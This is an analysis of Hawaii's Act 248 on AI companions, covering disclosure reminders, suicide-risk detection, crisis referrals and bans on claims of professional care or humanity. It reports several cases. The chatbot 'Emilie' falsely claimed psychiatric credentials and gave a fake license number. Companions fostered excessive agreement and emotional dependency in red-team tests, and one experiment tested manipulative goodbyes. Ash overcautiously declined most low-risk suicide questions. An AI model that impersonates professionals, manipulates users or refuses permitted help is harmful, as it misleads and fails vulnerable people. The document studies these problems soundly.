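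**Voice-only use.** A smart speaker or a talking stuffed bear has no screen for the label. A toy maker could argue that a tag sewn onto the bear is a persistent visible disclaimer, but a tag is easy to overlook and some children can't read it, so spoken messages are the better choice. The Act describes the hourly reminder as "appearing", which suggests text, but a court would probably accept speech, since many voice-only products could not otherwise use the timed messages. A phone app in voice mode is harder to judge because the label may stay on the screen while the phone is in the user's pocket. An operator that wants to be safe should have the app speak the messages too.

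The Act doesn't define "session" or "continuous", so it is unclear which notices are required when a user returns after a pause. Suppose she stops for dinner at 4:50 and comes back at 5:20. If her return starts a new session, the operator must give her another opening notice at 5:20 and a break reminder by 6:20. If the old session is still running and the pause counts toward its time, a reminder was due at 5:00, while she was away.

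An operator could also claim that the session is the same but the interaction is no longer continuous, which would excuse it from the opening notice and restart the hour. At the extreme, that reading would let an app with one endless chat thread give a single opening notice and then very few reminders. The definition of an AI companion counts against this reading because it refers to information from "prior interactions or user sessions", which implies that a session can end while the relationship continues. The operator can avoid the dispute by showing the user one message at 5:20 that serves as both opening notice and break reminder, and another by 6:20.

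### Whether users already know

People who aren't told whether they are talking to a human or a machine often get it wrong. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people mistook GPT-4, given a persona, for a human 54% of the time, so they did no better than guessing. The 2025 study used a harder test, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine at once, and newer models passed that too.

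Machines are easier to detect when they speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly identified 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine, and correctly classified 73% of all dialogues. But the judges had been told to look for a machine, and people with no reason to be suspicious would probably do worse.

Most companion users, by contrast, sought out a chatbot. Participants in *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025) described deep emotional attachments to chatbots while denying that these had human qualities such as sentience. A survey of 1,009 British users aged 13 to 18, reported in Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026), found that 77% believed that AI companions cannot feel. But 56% believed that they can think or understand, and 52% had confided in one about something serious. A label reading "AI" does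 not correct the belief that a companion understands, because these teenagers already know that it is AI.

ConnectSafely's *AI Isn’t Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is* cites a 2026 Common Sense Media assessment of AI toys, which found that young children "cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people." Young children probably need the notice most but are the least likely to understand it.

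### Whether disclosure changes trust or attachment

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence, from two randomized studies with 492 university students in Germany. Each student spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to personal questions with a partner, whose answers either a person or Google's PaLM 2 model had written beforehand. The students then rated on a nine-step scale how close they felt to the partner.

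Telling students that their partner was an AI weakened the bond a little but did not prevent it. Average closeness was 3.72 when the researchers said the partner was an AI and 4.17 when they said it was human. Closeness still grew during the conversation, by 1.03 points with the AI label and 1.21 with the human label.

Another result supports the general notice more strongly. On emotional topics, students who believed all their partners were human felt closer to the AI (4.48) than to real people (3.85). An undisclosed machine can therefore be better than a person at making a stranger feel close, at least over 15 minutes of text. However, the experiment tested a single label at the start, not hourly reminders to someone who has used a companion for months.

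Disclosure also affects trust, though perhaps not emotional trust. *CompanionSim* (2026) had people rate simulated chatbots. Statements in which a chatbot described itself as AI made it less likable and lowered "cognitive trust", roughly the user's confidence that it is competent and reliable. The study found no such reduction in "affective trust", which is closer to an emotional bond. Lower confidence may be useful in itself, since 53% of the teenagers in the Bangor survey had moderate to complete trust in their companions' information and advice.

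### The argument that reminders can hurt isolated users

In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that repeated reminders may be ineffective or even harmful. Laestadius is a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Campos-Castillo studies media and technology at Michigan State University. They were responding to laws such as New York's, under which the reminder must also state that the companion cannot feel human emotion. Most of the teenagers in the Bangor survey already believed that.

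Campos-Castillo explained why reminders could do harm in an interview with Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*. People attached to chatbots already know that the chatbots aren't human, and many confide in them because they expect a machine not to judge or tease them. Confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder could deepen the dependence it was meant to prevent. It could also sadden people who value the companion and wish it were real. Laestadius added, in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, that someone who already feels isolated may feel "even more alone". The two researchers warn that, in the most extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in a user who wants to join the companion in its own reality.

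This was an opinion paper that called for research on the wording and timing of reminders. The experiment by Kleinert and colleagues is also some evidence against its argument. Students who thought they were talking to an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close, the opposite of what one would expect if knowing drew people in. But the researchers excluded anyone with mental health problems, so the result may not hold for the isolated users Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are worried about.

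Notices have purposes besides preventing attachment. Gausen and colleagues point out that people who don't know they are talking to AI may share sensitive information, trust advice too much or fall for fraud. Leaving the illusion undisturbed may also harm users. *Tool or Companion?* argues that simulated empathy and constant validation may gradually change how users see themselves, other people and sources of support, although it presents some of these mechanisms as hypotheses.

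The objection is therefore weak against the general notice, which protects people who would otherwise be deceived and which an operator may need to give only once. It is more persuasive against the hourly message. Laestadius wants researchers to find out when operators should pause reminders, but the Act has no exception for users in distress. If the 15-year-old got her last reminder at 5:00 and is describing the worst day of her life at 5:58, she is about to get a message telling her to take a break and reminding her that she isn't talking to a human.

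An operator can reduce this risk by sending the message early, during a calmer part of the conversation, since the Act sets only a minimum frequency. It can also word the message kindly and suggest someone she could talk to. Or it can use the label, which doesn't interrupt the conversation, but people stop noticing labels that are always there, a problem Gausen and colleagues also raise.

### Whether break prompts shorten sessions

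No trial of break reminders in companion chatbots appears to have been published, so nobody knows whether the hourly message would get a teenager to stop. OpenAI added "gentle reminders" to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025 and said it would keep adjusting when and how they appear, but the announcement gave no figures on how many people took the breaks (9to5Mac, 2025).

A reminder that the chatbot is a machine probably does little for someone who already wants to stop using it and can't. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes a study of Reddit posts in which teenagers wrote about struggling to quit companion chatbots. A reminder may do more for a user who has lost track of time.

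A trial of break reminders would not be difficult to run. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,160 American adults chatted with a companion for 5 or 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Participants were randomly assigned a companion that either answered neutrally or played on their fear of missing out. A similar experiment could give half the participants a break reminder and measure how long everyone stayed, though it would need longer sessions and, for Hawaii's purposes, teenagers. Operators' annual reports won't provide this information, because the Act limits them to crisis referrals and the protocols on suicide and self-harm.

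## Responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm

Act 248 gives operators two duties concerning suicide and self-harm, both of which cover users of all ages. Operators must adopt a protocol for how their AI companions respond to messages about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including reasonable efforts to refer users to a crisis service such as a hotline or text line. They must also, in the Hawaii State Legislature's words, "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation and the risk of self-harm". Suicidal ideation means thinking about killing oneself, with or without a plan.

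The referral duty requires only reasonable efforts, but the measurement duty has no such qualifier. An operator that measures nothing is in breach, yet the Act provides very little detail about what measuring involves.

### What the Act leaves open

The January bill already required "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, a phrase also used in California's *CA SB243*. The conference committee added the risk of self-harm, according to its report. Neither the January bill nor the final Act names a method or defines "evidence-based methods".

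The Act doesn't specify whom the operator must measure. The operator could screen everyone at sign-up, assess only users who bring up suicide, or estimate how common suicidal talk is across its service. Assessing only users who bring up suicide fits the Act best. A service-wide estimate doesn't help the individual user, and screening everyone would collect mental health data from people who have shown no sign of distress, even though the Act's findings warn against mandatory data collection.

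The Act also doesn't specify when to measure, which instrument to use, or what happens after a referral. The operator may end the chat or continue it, and doesn't have to alert a parent, have an employee read the conversation, call emergency services or check on the user the next day.

A prompt "regarding" suicidal ideation or self-harm triggers the protocol, a test that is both too wide and too narrow. It arguably covers a student's question about Hamlet's "To be, or not to be". It does not cover a message from a man who says he has stopped sleeping, eating and seeing his friends, though this would concern a mental health worker. The measurement duty may cover him, because a person can be at "risk of self-harm" without mentioning it.

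The January bill, as the Hawaii State Legislature published it, required a second protocol to prevent the service from producing suicide or self-harm content, but the final law does not. Google asked for it to be deleted in a February letter, which is in the same file as the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). Google called the second protocol duplicative and "not technically feasible", saying that its products give no response once they identify a violating prompt or output. The Senate committees deleted it as duplicative, according to their report to the Hawaii State Legislature.

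The two protocols overlapped, but one governs the reply to a user who brings up suicide, while the other would have covered a companion that encourages it. The final Act requires reasonable measures against outputs that encourage a user to seriously injure someone else, but it has no equivalent sentence about outputs that encourage the user to die. The state could argue that a protocol allowing such encouragement would not be a protocol for responding to suicidal users. It could add that operators' annual reports must describe their protocols against responses that promote suicide, which presupposes that they have some.

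### Noticing that someone is at risk

Suppose a 40-year-old man talks to a companion app every night. On Monday he says he can't sleep, on Wednesday that he skipped dinner with his friends again, and on Friday that his family would manage fine without him. The first step in a workable protocol is to detect Friday's message and connect it with the earlier ones.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, responds to users who may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot itself looks for signs of risk and offers crisis resources. Separately, a fast classifier scans the user's messages for anything possibly relevant, and a slower language model checks the messages the classifier flags. If the language model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, whatever the chatbot is saying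 at the time.

The chatbot and the classifier catch different cases. In a sample of 20,000 conversations from late 2025, clinicians confirmed 80 involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. In one, the classifier missed a code of shapes and colors that the user had invented for suicidal thoughts, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, and the sample covers only users who agreed to share their data. Still, the two-part design is useful for Hawaii because even a small operator can add a separate classifier to a model it rents, which partly answers Aidgentic's complaint.

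Gradual disclosure is harder to detect. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested it with three community mental health support workers from London. They wrote nine scenarios in which a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, while showing five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The signs appeared either together in the 21st message or one at a time, in every fifth message. Two support workers independently chose the reply they would expect, ranging from gently suggesting that the user seek support to setting the task aside to deal with the user's safety. A model met the standard if its reply was at least as strong as both workers expected.

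| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The support workers expected almost the same replies in both conditions, so the drop reflects a weakness in the models. The finished products may do better, since the researchers tested the models without the instructions, classifiers and memory that companies add. But real conversations can run to thousands of messages, and this experiment can't show what happens at that length.

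None of the signs in these scenarios was a stated suicidal crisis, so most of the conversations probably wouldn't trigger Hawaii's referral duty. Peart and colleagues make the same criticism of California's and New York's laws. But an AI companion by definition retains information from earlier sessions, so its operator will struggle to explain why the product couldn't connect a user's insomnia on Monday with a remark on Friday.

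Chatbots can handle indirect language less well even without the delay. In one study that Peart and colleagues summarize, DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but 52% of implicit ones. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. Its published chart for that test concerns users who ask for instructions for suicide or self-harm, where the danger is clear from the words.

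### Why most alarms would be false

Few users are in a suicidal crisis in any given week, so even an accurate detector will flag many people who aren't. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, an app with 100,000 weekly users would have about 150 such users each week.

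Suppose the app's detector flags 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). It would flag 135 of the 150 people at risk, but also 1% of the other 99,850, or about 1,000 people, so only about one alert in eight would be correct.

Published figures for a real detector are slightly better. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations without seeing the software's results. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model the researchers used to audit the app had flagged all six, and five of the other 594.

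| | Illustrative detector | Ash's audit model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 100% (6 of 6) |
| Specificity | 99% | 99.2% (589 of 594) |
| Found, of 150 people at risk | 135 | 150 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 840 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 12% | 15% |

The detector's 100% sensitivity is based on six cases. The researchers' margin of error extends down to 54% sensitivity, which would mean missing 69 of the 150.

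On Ash, 6 of 11 alerts (55%) were correct. The share of correct alerts falls to 15% in the example only because the people the detector is meant to identify are rarer there. Ash's users came for mental health support, and about 1% of the sampled conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The rate on a companion app may be well above ChatGPT's, but nobody seems to have published one.

The units also differ, since OpenAI counted users over a week and Stamatis and colleagues counted conversations. Someone who has ten conversations with a companion in a week could be wrongly flagged in any of them. If all 100,000 users talked to one that often and the errors were independent, about 8,000 of them would set off at least one false alarm each week.

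The harm from false alarms depends on how the operator responds. Showing a crisis number to 840 people who don't need it briefly irritates them, but sending the police to their homes would be indefensible. An operator should therefore set a low threshold for offering a number and a much higher one for any response that involves other people.

### Assessing how serious the risk is

Once the detector has flagged Friday's message, the operator needs to estimate how much danger the man is in. The phrase "evidence-based methods for measuring" seems to fit this step best, and clinicians already have short questionnaires for this.

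The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, usually called the Columbia scale, has a six-question screening version. The first two questions cover whether the person has wished to be dead and whether they have thought about killing themselves. If they have thought about it, the next three cover method, intention and plan. The last question covers past attempts or preparations. The answers rank people by severity, so someone who has a plan and intends to carry it out ranks above someone who wishes they wouldn't wake up. Researchers validated the full scale on adolescents who had attempted suicide, on depressed adolescents in a drug trial, and on adults in psychiatric emergency care.

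The ASQ (Ask Suicide-Screening Questions) has four yes-or-no questions. Anyone who answers yes to any of them gets a fifth, about thoughts of suicide "right now." Its developers tested it on patients aged 10 to 21 in pediatric emergency departments. It produces a fair number of false alarms, which hospitals can accept because a clinician then evaluates everyone who screens positive.

The PHQ-9 is a depression questionnaire that many family doctors use. On its ninth item, patients report how often in the past two weeks they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Outpatients who report having these thoughts often are more likely to attempt suicide later. But the item combines a passive wish to be dead with thoughts of self-injury, and its designers built the questionnaire to measure depression rather than suicide risk.

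Researchers validate a questionnaire by comparing people's answers with an independent assessment or with what happens to them afterward. The result holds for those questions, asked of similar patients in a similar setting. A language model that reads a user's chat history and guesses how they would have answered is performing a different test, because nobody has asked them the questions. A user who has never mentioned a suicide plan in the chat may still have one.

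The operator could instead have the companion ask him the questions word for word. That is closer to what the researchers validated, and people may answer a machine more freely. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment with a virtual interviewer in which participants who believed it was fully automated reported being less afraid to disclose things about themselves. But a hospital patient knows why someone is asking, whereas the man on the app would hear the questions from a character that was flirting with him five minutes earlier. He would also have no clinician waiting to see him if he answered yes.

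Even clinicians predict suicide poorly. Peart and colleagues cite figures on 1,538 people who died by suicide within 12 months of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at the last contact. An operator shouldn't withhold a referral because a user's risk score is low. The score is more useful for deciding how urgently to respond.

An operator could probably defend either of two approaches under the Act: a recognized questionnaire in its original wording, or a detector it has tested against clinicians' blind judgments of its own users' conversations. An untested keyword list would be hard to call evidence-based. The Act doesn't require the operator to publish its evidence, but an operator that keeps none will have little to show an investigator.

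### What the companion should reply

Safety tests for chatbots have often checked whether the model refused a dangerous request. Refusing is appropriate when someone asks for instructions, but it isn't much help to a man who has just written that his family would manage without him.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested the content of models' replies, not only whether they refused. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and a checklist of what a good reply to each should contain. The best of 25 models earned 88% of the available points, and the median model earned 71%.

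The models were better at avoiding harm than at helping. The median model met 95% of the criteria for harmless replies but only 46% of those for de-escalation, or calming the situation. In 35% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still missed at least one step the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular service.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the incomplete conversations in that 35% and found that 77% still named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% offered no route to human help. Many of the incomplete replies would therefore meet the Act's minimum, which a hotline number alone may satisfy, while falling short of what the clinicians thought the person needed.

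Models scored about the same when users were planning to harm themselves (70%) as when they were already acting on it (72%). Scores varied much more between models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick met only 20% of the criteria for recognizing a crisis, while the best model met 93%. A small operator that builds its companion on a weak model inherits that weakness, and it also has a legal duty to make reasonable efforts.

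Some safeguards block a harmful response by returning nothing. One model in the study, as served by its provider, returned nothing in 7.5% of the conversations, including 34% of those where the user was becoming agitated but under 1% of those about planning suicide. A test that checks only for refusals would count each empty response as a success. An empty response can't satisfy Hawaii's referral duty, because the Act calls for a response that includes a referral. Google said in a letter that its products don't respond to prompts that violate its policies. That would be a problem if it applied to people in distress, but Google said in the same letter that it immediately refers users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

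A good reply to the man on the app would acknowledge what he wrote, ask directly whether he is thinking about suicide, tell him he can call or text the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, and leave the conversation open. People can reasonably disagree about the details. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether model responses to such conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

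### Whether people follow the referral

No published study appears to have tracked how many people contact a crisis service after a chatbot refers them to one. This is a large gap because the referral is the only part of the protocol that the Act spells out. Stamatis and colleagues write that researchers still need to find out how safety interventions affect whether people seek help. The Gavalas case, in which Google says Gemini gave the crisis number several times, shows that a referral can fail, but one case isn't enough to determine how often referrals work.

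Operators could fairly easily gather some evidence of whether referrals lead users to contact a crisis service. An app can count how many people tap the link to call or text. A tap doesn't prove that a conversation took place, but it is better evidence than the number of referrals issued, which is all the state will collect. An operator could also randomly vary the wording, for example by giving half of its users only the number and offering the other half help writing the first text message. A crisis service could ask callers where they found the number.

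### If the distress continues

If a user ignores the referral and keeps talking, the Act requires no specific response. Laws in Oregon, Colorado and Georgia do require an escalation procedure, according to Tobey and colleagues. Hawaii's protocol "includes but is not limited to" the referral, so the state could argue that a protocol with no plan for the next message is incomplete. The protocol also has to address each further message about suicide, because each one is a new prompt.

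Repeating the same paragraph each time would probably drive the user away, but dropping the subject is worse. In about a fifth of the multi-turn conversations in Rein and colleagues' sample of 200, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of its final reply. Ash stays in a more cautious mode for up to five more exchanges, or until the session ends. A companion could go further and ask the next evening how the user is, since unprompted emotional questions are part of what makes it an AI companion under the Act. An operator that removes those questions to avoid the definition also loses this way of following up.

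Longer conversations carry an extra risk that the companion will start agreeing with the user's darkest thoughts. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make one small Google model fail. Eighteen contained at least one violation. Excessive agreement was the most common violation, and 10 conversations showed emotional dependency. Because the testers deliberately attacked a single small model, the rate is weak evidence of how often violations occur with ordinary users, but an operator should run the same kind of test on its own product.

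The operator can also notify someone the user has chosen. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name a contact, who must accept the invitation within a week. If the automated system later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reviews the case, aiming for under an hour. If they agree it is serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason for concern and no transcript.

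Human review keeps most false alarms from reaching users' families, but it costs money. In the example above, Ash's audit model would produce about 990 alerts a week per 100,000 users. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 165 hours, the work of roughly four full-time reviewers. A small operator might send only the most serious alerts to reviewers and automatically show the other flagged users the crisis number.

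### Checking that the protocol works

An operator should test its protocol before a user is harmed, and it can do so with simulated users. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes such a test. Clinicians wrote profiles for ten simulated users at four levels of risk (none, low, high and immediate). Some of these users spoke openly and others only hinted. Clinicians then rated the conversations on a form that identifies the first failure in each, so the developer knows what to fix. Peart and colleagues' results are a good reason to run every scenario twice, once with the signs of distress in a single message and once with them spread across several.

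Simulated users don't invent private codes, so the operator also needs to review real conversations. The sample should include conversations the detector didn't flag, because reviewing only flagged ones won't show what it missed.

This means that employees or software read some of the most private things people type. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warned that operators may need to monitor conversations and keep sensitive mental health information under California's law. Hawaii's Act has the same problem. The House removed the bill's data limits, so the Act itself doesn't restrict how long an operator keeps a record that a user was suicidal, or who inside the company can see it. A careful operator would set its own limits and remove names before anyone reviews a conversation.

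### The objection that referrals cut off help

Aloha Independent Living Hawaii, an organization of people with disabilities, supported the bill's intent but asked legislators in April 1 testimony to make sure that the required protocols don't unintentionally cut people off from help with a disability or their mental health, especially during a crisis. Many disabled residents use conversational AI to communicate, find information and speak up for themselves. The organization also wanted the state to consult disabled people on future rules, which the Act doesn't require.

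The concern is realistic. A woman with chronic pain may want to talk about a suicide attempt ten years ago, or to prepare for a doctor's appointment at which she has to describe it. If every mention of it ends the chat, she loses the help she came for and learns not to bring the subject up. Caution can also spread to harmless questions. When Stamatis and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to several models, Ash directly answered only about 5% of those that clinicians had rated as very low risk, while OpenAI's GPT-5 models answered all of them. (The GPT-5 models also answered many high-risk questions, so the opposite policy has its own dangers.)

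In a survey for the charity Mental Health UK that Peart and colleagues cite, 20% of adults who had used chatbots for their mental health said this had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide.

The Act requires a referral but doesn't require the companion to stop talking, so an operator that shuts down the chat does so by choice. Ash's banner can appear while the chatbot continues an ordinary supportive conversation, for instance about past suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's published sample answer to a frightened user with delusions gives the 988 number and then asks the user to keep talking.

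The Act gives operators some reason to be overcautious, though. The state can penalize a company that fails to make reasonable efforts to refer users, but nothing in the Act penalizes one that refers them too often or ends the conversation. Ending the conversation is also the easiest way to avoid a worse response from the companion. The legislature could have prevented this with a sentence requiring operators to keep support available after a referral.

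The wording helps disabled users in one respect, because it lists text lines alongside hotlines and refers to "other appropriate crisis services". A telephone number is hardly appropriate for someone who can't hear or speak, so an operator that knows a user communicates only by text should offer a service they can reach by text.

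## Preventing claims of professional care, claims to be human, and encouragement of violence

Apart from the crisis protocol, Act 248 has three rules on what an AI companion may tell users of any age. Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final text of the bill, an operator must:

- not "cause or program" a companion to indicate that it is designed to provide professional mental or behavioral health care
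- take reasonable measures against statements that would lead a reasonable person to think the companion is human, when the user is seeking or receiving crisis help for self-harm or suicide
- take reasonable measures against outputs that encourage the user to seriously injure someone else

The ban on claiming to provide professional care is the strictest of the three rules because good precautions are no defense. An operator that causes one such claim has broken the law even if its filters blocked many others. But the ban covers only claims that the operator causes, while the rules on seeming human and on violence also require the operator to guard against output the model generates on its own.

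### How the ban on professional claims became stricter

The January bill had two qualifiers that the Act lacks. It barred operators from "knowingly or intentionally" causing a service to make a statement that "explicitly indicates" it is designed to provide professional care. The House judiciary committee deleted "knowingly or intentionally" in April, according to its report (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026), after the Office of Consumer Protection objected to those words. The conference committee then dropped "explicitly."

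Dropping "explicitly" matters because chatbots that pose as therapists usually talk about themselves, not about the software. A character that recites its license number indicates what the service is designed to do without explicitly stating it, and the provision now covers that.

The legislature's conference report doesn't mention this deletion, so a company could argue that it was technical and that only explicit claims count. That argument is weak, since a court would have to put back a word that the legislature took out. But the state should answer it carefully, because the state benefits from the same argument about the unlisted "and" in the definition of an operator.

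Brestovansky reported in February that the bill would prevent an AI from "explicitly claiming" to provide professional care, which was accurate then but isn't now. The Act doesn't mention licenses, so a companion that calls itself an experienced but unlicensed counselor may be making a forbidden claim.

In the final rewrite, the conference committee deleted a protection for minors. The House draft published by the Hawaii State Legislature had also required reasonable measures to prevent anything that would lead a known minor to believe the service was providing professional mental health, medical or therapeutic services. That rule applied no matter who caused the claim, and it covered physical medicine as well as mental health.

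### Which statements the ban covers

Assume that the operator wrote each of these lines into its companion's instructions:

| Statement | Does it indicate professional mental health care? |
|---|---|
| "I'm a licensed therapist." | Yes |
| "I can assess whether you need antidepressants." | Probably, because this is a psychiatrist's job |
| "This app uses cognitive behavioral therapy." | Unclear |
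| "I'm here to support you." | No, because a friend would say the same |
| "I'm a heart surgeon." | No, because the Act covers only mental and behavioral health |

Cognitive behavioral therapy is a structured treatment in which patients learn to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Self-help books also teach it, so naming the method doesn't necessarily promise professional care. An app that says it treats depression with the method is probably claiming to provide professional care. A safer version would be "I can show you an exercise from cognitive behavioral therapy, but I'm an AI and this isn't treatment."

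Context can affect whether a statement implies professional care. "I'm here to support you" is more likely to imply it when it comes from a character called Dr. Lee who has just welcomed the user to "our session."

The ban applies to what the operator makes the companion say. It probably doesn't cover an app store listing that advertises "your personal AI therapist" if the companion never repeats the claim. The state would have to challenge the listing under section 480-2's general ban on deceptive practices.

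### Advice without the claim

The Act bans claims of professional care but not mental health advice. As long as a companion doesn't present its advice as professional care, it can tell a user that his symptoms sound like depression, teach him a breathing exercise, or even suggest that he stop taking his medication without breaking this rule. Other laws may still apply, because the Act leaves them in force. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT violated California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health struggles, but such advice alone would not violate Hawaii's ban.

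The ban also has no exception for true claims. This could cause problems for purpose-built therapy chatbots, some of which are supported by evidence. In a trial published in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen more than twice as much in the Therabot group as in the waiting-list group.

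The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is easy to beat, and staff monitored the conversations, so it doesn't show that Therabot works as well as a therapist or would be safe unsupervised. It also provides no evidence for romantic companions that take on a therapist persona. If an app like Therabot met the definition of an AI companion, its operator could not have it describe itself as professional care, however good its results. A badly made companion that gave the same kind of advice would comply as long as it didn't claim to be professional care.

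### Who "causes" a claim

The leading example of a chatbot with false credentials comes from Pennsylvania, which sued the maker of Character.AI under the state's medical licensing law on May 1, 2026. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He chose "Emilie", described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

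The investigator told Emilie that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have attended medical school at Imperial College London and to be licensed in Pennsylvania, and it gave a false license number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

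Emilie's statements would clearly indicate professional care under Hawaii's Act. It is much harder to say whether the company caused them, because a user created the character, as the law firm Dechert pointed out. Pennsylvania accuses the company of "allowing" Emilie to talk to the public while posing as a doctor, but Hawaii's ban uses the words "cause or program." A neighboring provision does say that operators must "not allow" a companion to discourage a known minor from leaving a chat. Since the legislature could have used that wording to make operators responsible for whatever their products say, "cause or program" presumably means something narrower.

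The state would reply that a user who types a one-line description isn't the only cause of what follows. The company's model generated the replies, and its search function led the investigator to the character. Pennsylvania's complaint doesn't specify whether Emilie's creator supplied the license number or the model invented it. The difference could matter a lot in Hawaii, because an invented number is more plausibly the company's doing.

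The state's case would be strong if the operator wrote the therapist character, recommended it to users, or left it up after a complaint. It would be weak if a user wrote a therapist character for his own private use and the operator didn't know. Ignorance alone is no longer a defense, but the state must still show that the operator did something to cause the claim.

The same difficulty arises when no one asked for a therapist. Suppose a company instructs its companion to be a warm listener, and the model tells a user that it is a trained counselor. The company didn't program that claim, but it may have caused it if it released the model after tests showed the same behavior, or if its instructions made the claim likely, for example by naming the character "Dr. Maya" and telling it never to break character. Otherwise the company has probably not broken the rule. This gives operators a reason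 not to test their companions, since the results could be used as evidence that they caused such a claim.

A careful operator would block professional titles in the names and descriptions of user-made characters, instruct the model to deny having credentials, and test whether it does.

### Other official action on therapist characters

The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* refers to several characters that claimed to be licensed medical professionals, including psychiatrists, and announces a form, hotline and email address for reporting others. Texas has also investigated Character.AI over chatbots that pose as mental health professionals, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*.

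Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that the states' investigations had found possible violations involving chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. The states want any buyer to remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or attorneys. Act 248 doesn't plainly require that, because it uses the words "cause or program."

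These actions are good evidence that therapist characters are common and popular on at least one service. They don't show how many users believed the characters, and they haven't established that the company broke the law. Pennsylvania's claims are allegations, and the notice in the bankruptcy case is not a lawsuit.

### Seeming human to someone in crisis

The January bill protected known minors from companions' claims to be human or sentient at any time. The Senate committees' draft, the Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 SD1* (2026), replaced that protection with the rule on seeming human to a user in crisis, which also protects adults but applies only during a crisis. The House later restored a version of the rule for minors, but the conference committee deleted it. As a result, nothing in the Act prohibits a companion from telling a 14-year-old who is not in crisis that it is sentient.

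The crisis rule applies when a user is "seeking or receiving crisis intervention services", but it is not obvious when that is. The Act defines crisis intervention as communication meant to give immediate support to "a user" who mentions self-harm or suicide, and it defines a user as someone with an account or profile on a companion. The companion's own supportive reply fits that definition, so the rule would apply from the moment a user mentions suicide and the companion tries to help. This reading seems better than one that counts only hotlines and similar services. Under that narrower reading the rule would rarely matter, because people talking to a hotline counselor aren't usually chatting with a companion at the same time.

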